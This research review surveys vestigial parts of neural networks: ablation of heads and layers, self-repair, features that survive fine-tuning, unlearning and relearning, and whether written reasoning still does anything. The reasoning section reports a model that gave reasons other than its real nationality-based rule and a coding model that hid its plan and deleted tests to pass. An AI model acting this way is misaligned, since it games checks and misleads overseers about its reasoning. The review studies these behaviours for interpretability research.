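More importantly, the figure measures how many heads are inactive on a given input, not how many are dead. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and 120 are inactive on each input. They could be the same 120 every time, or every head could be inactive on 12% of inputs, in which case none would be dead. In one OLMo model, the share of inactive heads in each layer was similar on three benchmarks. This would be expected if the same heads were always inactive, but it could also happen if different heads in a layer were inactive on different inputs. Finding dead heads would require checking which ones are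 inactive on every input in a large and varied sample.

### Removing the same heads on every input

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, were among the first to show that trained transformers can work without many of their attention heads. They removed the same heads for all inputs, which is a stricter test than choosing heads separately for each input. Their main model translated English into French, and they scored its translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

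One part of the model had 96 heads. Removing them one at a time changed the score by a statistically significant amount in only eight cases, and four of those were improvements. The largest drop was about half a point from a score of 36. The effects were partly consistent across different kinds of text, with a correlation above 0.5 between two test sets.

When Michel and colleagues removed heads together, they could take out about 20% of all the heads in the translation model, and 40% of those in a version of BERT, before performance dropped noticeably. Removing more made it fall sharply. So although nearly every head in the 96-head part could be removed on its own, most of the model's heads could not be removed together. Most layers worked well with only one head, but reducing the last of the layers that connect the two languages to a single head lowered the translation score by more than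 13 points.

They also repeated the joint removal at successive epochs while training a smaller translation model. In the first two epochs, the score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that all the heads were about equally important. From epoch 10 onwards, the model kept 85 to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

Some heads may therefore have lost an early use, which would make them vestiges. But the scores are relative to the whole model's score at each epoch, so the useful heads may instead have improved while the others stayed the same. One could distinguish between these explanations by removing, at epoch 2, the heads that are dispensable at epoch 40 and measuring the drop in points.

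### Removing whole layers

Recent studies show that the effect of removing a layer depends heavily on the task. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set one layer at a time to zero in models based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On factual questions, the worst single removal lowered accuracy by 10 to 30%. On mathematical problems, removing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, lowered accuracy by 60 to 80%. The Qwen model still wrote fluent text without layer 23.

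The format of the test matters too. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice mathematics questions and found that removing an early layer lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points. Choosing among given answers is evidently a much less sensitive test than working out a solution step by step.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned the pruned models on answers written by the intact ones. A Llama model recovered nearly 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 63% on tasks that required a written answer. Performance fell most on mathematics and programming, while summarization was fairly robust to the removal of single layers.

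Retraining did not fully restore the pruned models' accuracy, even under favorable conditions. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned pruned models on the intact models' solutions to grade-school math problems, then tested them on new problems of the same type. Pruning had reduced the Llama model's accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 51.5%. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%.

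Part of the loss was in basic skills. The pruned models made mistakes such as 32 × 6 = 364, and did worse even on sums with single-digit answers, like (7 + 5) − 6. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to close parentheses correctly in code.

A layer that supports a rarely needed skill can look redundant when the loss is averaged over ordinary text. If removing the layer raises the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000 and changes nothing else, the average loss rises by 0.0002. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) found that the choice of measure also changes which layers seem dispensable. Selecting layers by their effect on the loss on text mostly picked out neighboring layers in the middle and later parts of the network, while selecting them by how clearly the model preferred correct answers on a task gave a more scattered set.

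These results give reason to doubt that a layer is vestigial when the evidence is only that removing it barely changes average loss or a few multiple-choice scores. They don't show that every layer is necessary. Shrestha and colleagues could remove some early layers in Qwen and some deep layers in Llama, one at a time, with little effect on any of the tasks they tried.

### Backup heads and self-repair

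Removing a part can also seem harmless because other parts compensate. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". They found three heads that copy the correct name, "Mary", to the output. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 5%, because other heads then supplied the name.

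Removing one head at a time can give misleading results when another head compensates, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model must choose between two answers. Head A normally adds 3 to the correct answer's lead. Head B adds nothing when A is present, but adds 2.8 when A is missing. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)).

| Heads removed | Added by A | Added by B | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
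| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.049 |
| A | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.059 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.049 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

B looks useless and A looks nearly useless when each is tested separately, but removing both raises the loss about 60 times as much as the two separate removals combined. A researcher who deletes either one first will then find that the other is essential.

A real model has too many combinations of heads to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs alone. To check whether the 26 heads they had identified accounted for the whole behavior, Wang and colleagues removed groups of those heads from both the full model and the isolated circuit. The two behaved alike when the groups were chosen at random. But a search designed to find discrepancies found groups whose removal affected the two very differently, so the full model had other ways of doing the task.

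Backup heads may do work even when the main heads are intact. Four of the eight that Wang and colleagues examined behaved much like the main name-copying heads before any removal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that backup heads also copy names in ordinary text. When they gave the backup heads the information that the main heads normally receive, the backup heads began copying names in the test sentences too. One possible explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and the output of the first to do it signals to the others that it is done.

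Compensation can also come from components that normally work against the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the scores of names they attend to. Removing the name-copying heads makes these two attend to the name less, so they suppress it less. This effect accounted for 39% of the compensation in the name task.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in many models on ordinary text and measured how much the rest of the network compensated. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If that amount is 0.5, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. They found this compensation, called self-repair, for many heads in later layers, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was so strong that removing a helpful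 head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair does not involve any backup component. Before a language model computes its scores, a normalization layer divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, and the head's direct effect changes by ΔD, then the score changes by

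(S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × ΔD.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the score is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the size of the stream offsets more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

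It is still unclear why networks compensate. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which would train a network to cope with missing parts, but the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout and still compensated strongly. Not every circuit has a backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person, as in "The bridge was inspected by the", or a thing, as in "The bridge was flooded by the". Cutting the 20 most important connections removed more than 90% of the effect in every model. When Punzo and colleagues removed the whole circuit and searched again, they found no strong replacement.

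### When removal itself does harm

Ablation can also make an unused part look useful. During training, later layers always receive inputs that include a head's usual output, so setting that output to zero may give them inputs unlike any they received before. Performance can then drop even if the head carried no information.

For instance, suppose a third head in the invented model adds 2 to the correct answer's lead on every input, and a later bias always subtracts 2. The two cancel, so a designer could delete both without changing the model's output. Setting only the head's output to zero would lower the lead from 3 to 1 and raise the loss from 0.049 to 0.313. Replacing the head's output with its average, 2, would correctly show no effect.

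Wang and colleagues used averages for this reason, after zeroing gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with the same structure but unrelated names, so the replacement kept the grammar and lost only the information about who received the drink. Rushing and Nanda instead replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. They also suggest keeping the final normalization fixed during an ablation. Zeroing tends to change the size of the residual stream the most, and in a small Pythia model it sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the removed head had been helping.

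Replacing a head's output with its average over many kinds of input can insert a value far from anything the head produces on a particular input, and replacing it with output from unrelated text can introduce misleading information. If an ablation hurts performance, it is worth repeating with a different replacement before concluding that the head was useful.

The problem is probably larger for layers than for inactive heads. Zeroing a head whose output is already tiny barely changes what later layers receive, but removing a whole layer can change it considerably. Some of the collapse in mathematics may therefore come from this disruption and not from the loss of an arithmetic skill stored in that layer. The pruned Llama model's recovery from 0.9% to 51.5% is consistent with this, since fine-tuning let the remaining layers adjust to the removal. However, the fine-tuning also taught mathematics,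 so the model may have relearned part of what it had lost. Fine-tuning the pruned model on text without any mathematics would help separate these explanations. If accuracy on mathematics still recovered, much of the original drop must have come from disruption.

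## Pretrained features that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on a smaller dataset, usually at a much lower learning rate. If an ability does not help on the new data, training stops reinforcing it from the first step, so researchers know when the disuse began. Weight decay has little effect in a typical fine-tuning run, so if the ability disappears, gradient updates must have overwritten it.

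### Models with a known ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, built small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They compiled some with Tracr, a library that converts a short program directly into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. The main task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a string.

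The trained models first learned to count several letters, mostly *a*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps to count only *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could find the answer by the rule

count of *b* = count of *a* + 1.

When only one in a thousand counting examples in pretraining concerned *b*, the models came to rely on this shortcut and did well on new strings only when the rule held. Their accuracy at counting *a* quickly collapsed, so they appeared to have lost the old ability.

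Three tests found it still there:

- With a learning rate a hundredth of the pretraining average, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*, while accuracy at counting *b* fell.
- A linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to a network's activations, could usually recover the count of *a* from about the same layers as before fine-tuning. Recovery became worse only when *b* had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was ten times higher.
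- The compiled models still attended to *a* after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate.

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of an ability that it left nearly intact. In the shortcut runs, however, the model still has to count *a* before it can add 1, so the old ability is not a vestige. When the shortcut was missing and the learning rate was higher, the compiled model's attention pattern changed. The ability therefore seems to have survived best where it was still useful.

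### In use, suppressed or unused

A pretrained feature that survives fine-tuning can be in one of three states. Removing the feature and measuring the loss on the fine-tuning task helps distinguish them.

| State | Example | Effect of removing the feature | Vestige? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | A count of *a* to which the model adds 1 | The loss rises | No |
| Suppressed | A fact that lower layers encode and upper layers keep out of the answer | None, unless the part that blocks the fact relies on it | Only if there is no effect |
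| Unused | A count of *a* that no later layer responds to | None | Yes |

Pretrained features are difficult to classify as vestigial when fine-tuning suppresses a subject. A network trained to avoid a subject may need to recognize it first, in which case the feature that recognizes it is still in use. If later layers just block the output regardless of that feature, the feature no longer helps and is a vestige, while the blocking part is a useful new component.

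All of this is relative to the new loss. The same feature might still lower the loss on pretraining text.

### Relearning speed and its control

Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models to count *a* again. Reconnecting a feature takes less training than rebuilding it, so fast relearning is evidence that the ability persisted. Suppose the feature contributes g · f(x) to the output, where f(x) is the feature's activation and g is the weight connecting it to the output. If fine-tuning only set g to zero, the gradient on g still contains f(x) as a factor, so training can start restoring g at the first step and has to change only that one number. If fine-tuning overwrote f, the network has to relearn f from examples.

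The number of steps means little without a control that never had the ability, because any pretrained network may learn a related task quickly. The control here was a model that had learned to count *b* but had never counted *a*. It needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the higher learning rate. Models that had once counted *a* needed 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pretraining. If *b* had been rare, which is also the case where the pruning test found the wrapper, they needed about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the control.

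In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained language models on simple children's stories, some with plot twists. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. Of the three fine-tuning procedures, the one that combined filtering with randomization reduced twists to the level of a control model pretrained on stories without twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model.

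| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The other two procedures left twists in 31 to 69% of stories, so the quick return of twists after those procedures is weaker evidence. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing methods at nearly equal levels of forgetting.

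Nearly all the percentages for the story models are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories. If so, 56% versus 31% is nine stories versus five. The loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

A model can also recover quickly because the new training restores the form of an answer rather than its content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery of forgotten material depends more on shared sentence structure than on shared topic. A stricter test is to retrain a model on some of the forgotten facts and question it about others, since a model that never learned where a person was born cannot work it out from other people's birthplaces.

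### Low-rank adapters leave the original weights in place

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which freeze each original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank 32, W contains about 16.8 million weights and the adapter about 262,000. Training the adapter doesn't change W, so it cannot delete anything stored there, and removing the adapter restores the pretrained network exactly.

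An adapter can still cancel part of W's effect. If a developer adds BA to W permanently and keeps no copy of the original, the canceled part really is gone. But this part is small, because

rank(W + BA) ≥ rank(W) − r,

where r is the adapter's rank. A rank-32 adapter can eliminate at most 32 of the 4,096 independent directions in such a matrix. It can block many abilities by acting on a few directions that they all pass through, but most of the weights behind them have to remain.

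With adapters, weight decay shrinks A and B, which pulls the network back towards its pretrained state rather than away from it. The survival of pretrained features in such a model therefore does not show whether training removes unused features, because the method prevents their removal.

### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

To look for lost features without choosing an ability in advance, researchers use sparse crosscoders. A crosscoder is a separate small network fitted to the activations of two or more models at once. It describes each token by a short list of active features from a shared dictionary, and gives each feature its own direction in each model. If d_base and d_tuned are a feature's directions before and after fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model's share of the feature is

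‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖).

A share of 0 means only the base model has the feature, 1 means only the fine-tuned model has it, and 0.5 means both have it equally.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two base models on identical data using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers when they are correct. In both cases most features had shares near 0.5, and the number of features fell off roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialized features, while reinforcement learning changed less.

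Behavior changed much more than the features did. After supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems, the larger model's accuracy on a test of everyday knowledge fell from 77.6% to 30.1%. After reinforcement learning it was 76.1%. The supervised fine-tuned model still shared most of its features with the original. It may have kept its knowledge but lost access to it, or lost the habit of answering in the expected form.

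Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, measured how often a model uses each feature. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. They studied a student with 1.5 billion parameters under three teachers. For each input, they recorded whether a feature fired only before distillation, only after it, both times or neither.

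Over 3 million tokens, every feature that fired at least ten times in one version also fired in the other. Between 98.2 and 99.6% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. The largest changes were often in features for words that steer an argument. With one teacher, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often.

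Small changes of this kind can matter. Training the student on the teacher's own answers before distillation raised its final average accuracy on three mathematics contests from 17.6% to 22.0%. Yu, Ye and colleagues then imposed the same shifts in feature activity on an unprepared student, without changing its weights, and brought its accuracy close to the prepared student's. Applying the same shifts to randomly chosen features did not help.

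These comparisons show that fine-tuning keeps most pretrained features, but they cannot be used to count vestiges, because a firing rate only measures whether the network still computes a feature. A feature that kept firing after every later layer stopped responding to it would be a clear vestige, yet the comparison would show no change. To count vestiges, researchers would have to ablate the features that matter least to the new task, both before and after fine-tuning. The dictionary is also only an estimate, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) warns against treating crosscoder features as the network's true features.

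### Attention after fine-tuning

Attention heads also change little during fine-tuning. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scored head activity in models including versions of OLMo-2-7B saved after supervised fine-tuning and after each of two kinds of training on human preferences. The distribution of scores hardly changed at any stage, and every fine-tuned model's scores were closest to those of its own base model.

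However, a distribution does not track individual heads, so it could stay the same if one head became inactive and another became active. The scores also measure how active a head is, so they would not change if it began to carry different information at the same strength.

After fine-tuning, the share of attention heads that a model could do without on a multiple-choice exam rose from 8% to between 19 and 21% in OLMo-2-7B but fell from 17% to 11% in Llama-3.1-8B. If fine-tuning regularly left heads without a use, the share should have risen in both.

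### Whether unlearning erases knowledge

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, so they are the most direct test of whether further training can delete a feature. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "unlearning" too loosely, and that the proper standard is a model retrained without the unwanted data. Methods that make an answer less likely, replace it with another or teach the model to refuse do not aim to match such a model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, also separates methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended to suppress it, and notes that true removal is hard to guarantee.

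Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked the usual tests for whether knowledge has been removed, using models where the answer was known. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then tried to make the models forget 48 of these facts. For comparison, he trained models that never saw those 48 facts. He also built models that certainly still contained them, by applying unlearning only to the upper layers and leaving the lower layers identical to those of the model that knew the facts.

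He compared each model with a never-taught one using AUROC, a statistic that is 0.5 when a test cannot tell the two apart and 1 when it separates them completely. When the test used the models' answers, models with hidden facts scored between 0.51 and 0.58, too close to chance to be useful. Linear probes and relearning scored 0.65 or higher. The relearning test used the stricter design, retraining each model on half of the forgotten people and asking about the other half.

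The tests gave conflicting results when Kaleem applied them to two real unlearning methods. NPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, while RMU pushes the model's activations on the unwanted material towards a random direction. In the larger model, probes found the city in 11 to 17% of cases after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% in the never-taught model, so by this test the facts were gone. But in the relearning test, NPO scored 0.58 to 0.61 and RMU scored 0.82.

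The NPO result is weaker than it looks. With 48 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the statistic by about 0.06, and Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so he did not measure the test's noise level. Still, all three NPO runs in the larger model and both in the smaller one scored above 0.5.

Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to the old solution even when a linear probe can no longer read the fact from the activations. If so, the weights preserve a head start for learning, much like the nearly unused neurons that helped the modular addition network learn subtraction.

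The unlearned models also gave the correct city a much lower probability than the never-taught models did. In the smaller model, the average log probability was −9 without any teaching and about −33 and −36 after NPO, so the city became many billions of times less likely. Part of this drop was general damage, because the cities of people no model had learned about also became less likely, though by a smaller amount. If a model lowers the probability of the correct city more than those of the other eleven, it must still contain and use information that identifies the correct city. Kaleem compared probabilities across people, but comparing the cities for each person would settle whether the model does this.

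Incomplete removal is common but not inevitable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that one modification of existing unlearning methods consistently reduced how much models could relearn, when compared at similar levels of forgetting. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) treats reversible forgetting as a distinct state in which further training restores the knowledge but small disturbances do not.

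### Reasoning text that may no longer do anything

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), Caleb Biddulph proposed that reinforcement learning leaves parts of this text without a function. Although the text is an output, researchers can study it as they would a component, by removing it and measuring what changes.

The proposed cause is how reinforcement learning assigns credit. In simplified form, the update after one response is

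change in weights ∝ (R − R̄) × Σ_t ∇ log p(token t),

where R is the response's reward and R̄ is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Every token of a successful response gets the same multiplier, whether or not it helped. Text that merely tends to accompany correct answers therefore becomes more likely. If the network later learns to find the answer without writing anything, the reward gives it no reason to drop the text.

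Biddulph based the main test on an experiment from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge invented loan applications and rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, it followed this rule in 99.5% of cases but never gave nationality as a reason. It wrote about income, age and employment instead.

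At Biddulph's request, Arditi forced the trained model to answer immediately. It then followed the rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% when the instructions did not ask for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning text is vestigial and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would give 50%, and without the reasoning text the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

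Disrupting the format may well explain some of the drop. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide when to speak in a conversation, found that disrupting the format of the reasoning changes behavior by itself, so removing the reasoning overstates how much a model depends on its content.

Another result from Arditi and colleagues is evidence against the claim that the reasoning text has no effect on the answer. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the answer followed the reasoning much more often than the changed prompt. The reasoning already favored one recommendation. For example, it dismissed a $1,090 shortfall as minor for a Canadian but treated the same shortfall as a serious risk for an otherwise identical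 American.

The two experiments are compatible if the model has two routes to the answer. It can often read the answer directly from the prompt when there is no text, but it mostly follows the text when there is one. The model then does use the text, and the direct route is a partial backup.

It is also doubtful that this text was ever useful, since remarks about income never helped predict a reward that depended only on nationality. Arditi and colleagues gave the model a small reward for putting its reasoning in the required format, so training directly rewarded it for writing some text.

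Biddulph's better candidate is a programming model that OpenAI trained with a penalty for mentioning its plan to cheat by deleting the tests. The model wrote long attempts at a real solution and then deleted the tests anyway. These attempts may be left over from when they helped the model solve problems honestly. This account is speculative, and nobody has tested it by removing the attempts. Biddulph writes that he would not be very surprised if parts of his post were significantly wrong.

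Some models also write strings of odd or repeated words. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible explanations. Removing the odd words should hurt performance a great deal if they are an efficient private language, but do little or no harm if they are accidental by-products of credit assignment. In a later comment on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, Biddulph compares such words to the gradual drift of a language. Words that arose by drift never had a use, so they would not be vestiges either.

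### Later tests of reasoning text

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed the use of reasoning text through training. They cut off a model's reasoning after k of its T tokens and measured the probability p_k that it then gave to its final answer. The causal importance of the text is

(1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

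where JS is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 wherever the text is cut, the importance is zero.

Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answers. The causal importance of the text it wrote before answering fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Where the text ended up both unimportant and uninformative to an outside reader, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Any disruption to the format should make the text seem more important than it is, so the low values are fairly convincing.

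The best evidence for vestigial reasoning comes from tasks where the text's importance started high and ended near zero, since the text once had a measured use. These are probably a minority of the 18 tasks, because tasks that ended low tended to have started low.

The loss of function was avoidable. On eight tasks where importance had ended near zero, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained the model on a few reasoning examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Without examples, importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, it rose to about 0.4, and final accuracy was higher. The tasks could benefit from reasoning, so the text had been useless because of how the model learned them.

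A model's written reasoning can also be unnecessary on some questions and needed on others. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes on two large models could often read the final answer from the activations long before the reasoning ended, especially on easy questions. Stopping at that point saved up to 80% of the tokens on a general-knowledge exam but only up to 30% on difficult science questions, with similar accuracy. Reasoning that is unnecessary only on easy questions is not vestigial, just as an attention head is not vestigial if it is inactive on only some inputs.

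*Learning through Internalization* (2026) examines transformers that gradually learn to do written steps internally. As the transformers wrote out fewer steps, their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input declined. Written steps that seem replaceable on familiar problems may therefore still be needed on unfamiliar ones.

A reward for correct answers alone does not penalize useless text. A length penalty would, much as weight decay penalizes unused weights. One reader of Biddulph's post objected that such a penalty would mostly eliminate vestigial reasoning, and Biddulph agreed that it probably would. The tasks where causal importance fell to near zero would be good ones to test it on. If the text disappeared without any loss of accuracy, even on unfamiliar problems, it had no remaining use. But Biddulph advises against using the penalty in practice, because it could lead models to hide more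 reasoning in fewer words.

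## What leftovers imply for explaining components by their usefulness

The best argument for the adaptationist reading, the view that a component is there because it lowers the loss, relies on weight decay. Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss and weight decay shrinks everything else, so a structure that is still large after long training is probably useful.

### How far training pressure supports the argument

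For plain gradient descent with weight decay, the argument has an exact form. Once training has come to rest, the gradient of the loss L balances the decay on every weight, so ∇L = −λw. Let w be the list of one component's weights, and multiply all of them by a factor c. At c = 1, the loss changes with c at the rate

w · ∇L = −λ‖w‖².

Slightly enlarging any component would lower the training loss, and slightly shrinking it would raise the loss, unless all its weights were zero. A network that had fully converged would therefore contain no unused components except those whose weights were all zero.

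Real training rarely meets these conditions. Most runs stop before the weights stop changing, some use little or no decay, and Adam changes the balance. The benefit can also be tiny. If λ is 0.0001 and the component's weight vector has length 1, enlarging the component by 1% lowers the loss by only 0.000001. Even when enlarging a component slightly helps, the network might not do worse without it. Large size is therefore good evidence of usefulness only if weight decay has had many half-lives to act.

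### Which kind of adaptationism leftovers can refute

Biologists have argued for decades about a similar inference, from a trait's existence to its usefulness. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) separates three claims that biologists often conflate. None of these claims implies another, and each has a counterpart for networks.

| Kind | Claim about organisms | Counterpart for networks | Can leftovers refute it? |
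|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Selection alone largely predicts and explains how traits turn out | The loss alone largely predicts and explains which components a network has | Yes, if they are common enough |
| Methodological | Looking for adaptations is the best way to study organisms | Looking for a component's use is the best way to study it | Only indirectly |
| Explanatory | Apparent design is the big question in biology, and selection answers it | Good performance is what most needs explaining, and lowering the loss explains it | No |

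Empirical adaptationism is a claim about what usually happens, so a single vestige does not refute it. Orzack and Sober proposed testing the biological version by comparing a model that includes only selection with one that also includes other influences, such as chance and developmental constraints. If the selection-only model predicts a trait about as well, selection is a sufficient explanation. Godfrey-Smith would rather compare models of similar complexity, since a model with more factors usually fits better.

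The modular addition networks allow a rough version of this test. A researcher who knew only the task and the loss could perhaps predict that the network would find a general method for adding, but could not predict how many neurons would be nearly unused. That number fell from 84 to none when Sager and colleagues changed how the optimizer treated small gradients. Empirical adaptationism therefore does well here for the algorithm but badly for single neurons.

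The result of such a test also depends on which question is being asked. Novick (2026), in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, points out that "why this trait?" usually means "why this trait and not some other?" Selection may explain why a trait beat the available alternatives but not why others were never available. In the addition network, the task explains why there are several key frequencies but not why they are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

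Novick concludes that the three kinds of adaptationism are less independent than they look. A biologist who treats selection as the explanation of a trait must already have decided which question about the trait matters most, and that decision is explanatory adaptationism. This seems right about sweeping claims that the loss is the explanation of a network. It doesn't undermine narrower claims, such as that most neurons in a given layer lower the loss, and these are the ones that ablation can test.

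Even a narrow claim needs a choice of unit. The philosopher Mingjun Zhang argues that it is virtually impossible to test empirical adaptationism non-arbitrarily, and networks pose a similar problem. The share of useless parts in a network could be small if researchers count attention heads, larger if they count neurons and larger still if they count connections. No one has shown that any of these is the right unit for an overall verdict.

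Explanatory adaptationism is compatible with any number of leftovers. Godfrey-Smith's example is Richard Dawkins, who can accept that most genetic change at the molecular level is neutral because the small remainder produces the eyes and wings he wants to explain. Someone who wants to know why a language model translates well can likewise ignore its idle neurons. But Godfrey-Smith adds that how important a question is depends partly on the interests of the person asking. An engineer who wants to shrink the model, or an auditor who wants to know what it still contains after unlearning, has good reason to care about the idle parts.

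The biologist Ernst Mayr defended methodological adaptationism, the search for functions, by arguing that it had driven progress in physiology. The search can be useful even when it finds no function, because the failure directs attention to other causes. In this way, the unused neurons in the addition network led to a discovery about optimizers. But a researcher who expects a function may keep proposing new ones after each fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* notes that many biological studies still test an adaptive hypothesis without naming a rival.

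### Saphra's case for studying checkpoints

In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in *The Gradient*, the computer scientist Naomi Saphra (2023) argues that researchers who study only finished networks are prone to find an orderly pattern, such as a neuron that responds to one class of image, and wrongly infer that the network depends on it. The pattern may have lost its function during training, as the human tailbone did during evolution, or may be a side effect that never had one. Saphra recommends repeating the analysis at several training checkpoints to see whether the explanation still makes sense.

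In one example from Saphra's own research, text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. Training might have trapped them in different kinds of solution, or the worse cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually reach the better one. Examining only the finished models could not distinguish these explanations. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the center of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others did move to the better cluster.

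The essay concedes that causal claims require interventions, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. It also concedes that some claims need no history. People knew that eyes see long before they knew how eyes evolved, and researchers can show that a neuron activates in the presence of some property by studying only the finished network.

Given these concessions, the argument is strong against studies that only describe a finished network, for example by measuring selectivity or reading information out with a probe. It is weaker against ablation, which can show that a vestige does nothing now. Saphra responds in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), that switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts, not because its function is to handle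 French. Saphra says that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together during training.

That is a useful extra test, though two things can arise together because they share a cause. Saphra and colleagues found that one kind of language model developed an internal record of grammatical structure and, right afterwards, became much better at difficult grammar. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), by Stella Biderman, Saphra and others, recounts how the researchers then changed when this record appeared, to confirm that it led to the improvement. They used the checkpoints to find where to intervene, and the intervention makes the causal claim convincing.

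Historical explanations can become just-so stories too. In the interview, Saphra gives class-selective neurons as an example of a possible vestige, and Biderman and colleagues outright call these neurons a "vestigial remnant of early training". The experiments support a weaker claim, because nobody has shown that the selective neurons in a finished network are idle.

### Past usefulness is also an adaptive explanation

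A defender of the adaptationist reading can reply that vestiges confirm it. If a head exists because it once lowered the loss, its past usefulness explains it.

This is correct about the head's origin, but it no longer lets us infer from a component's presence that it is useful now, which was what made the reading attractive. It also doesn't explain why the head persists. If the attention head that first handled verb agreement in Pythia-1B has no other use now, it is still there because training ended before weight decay or new gradients had removed it.

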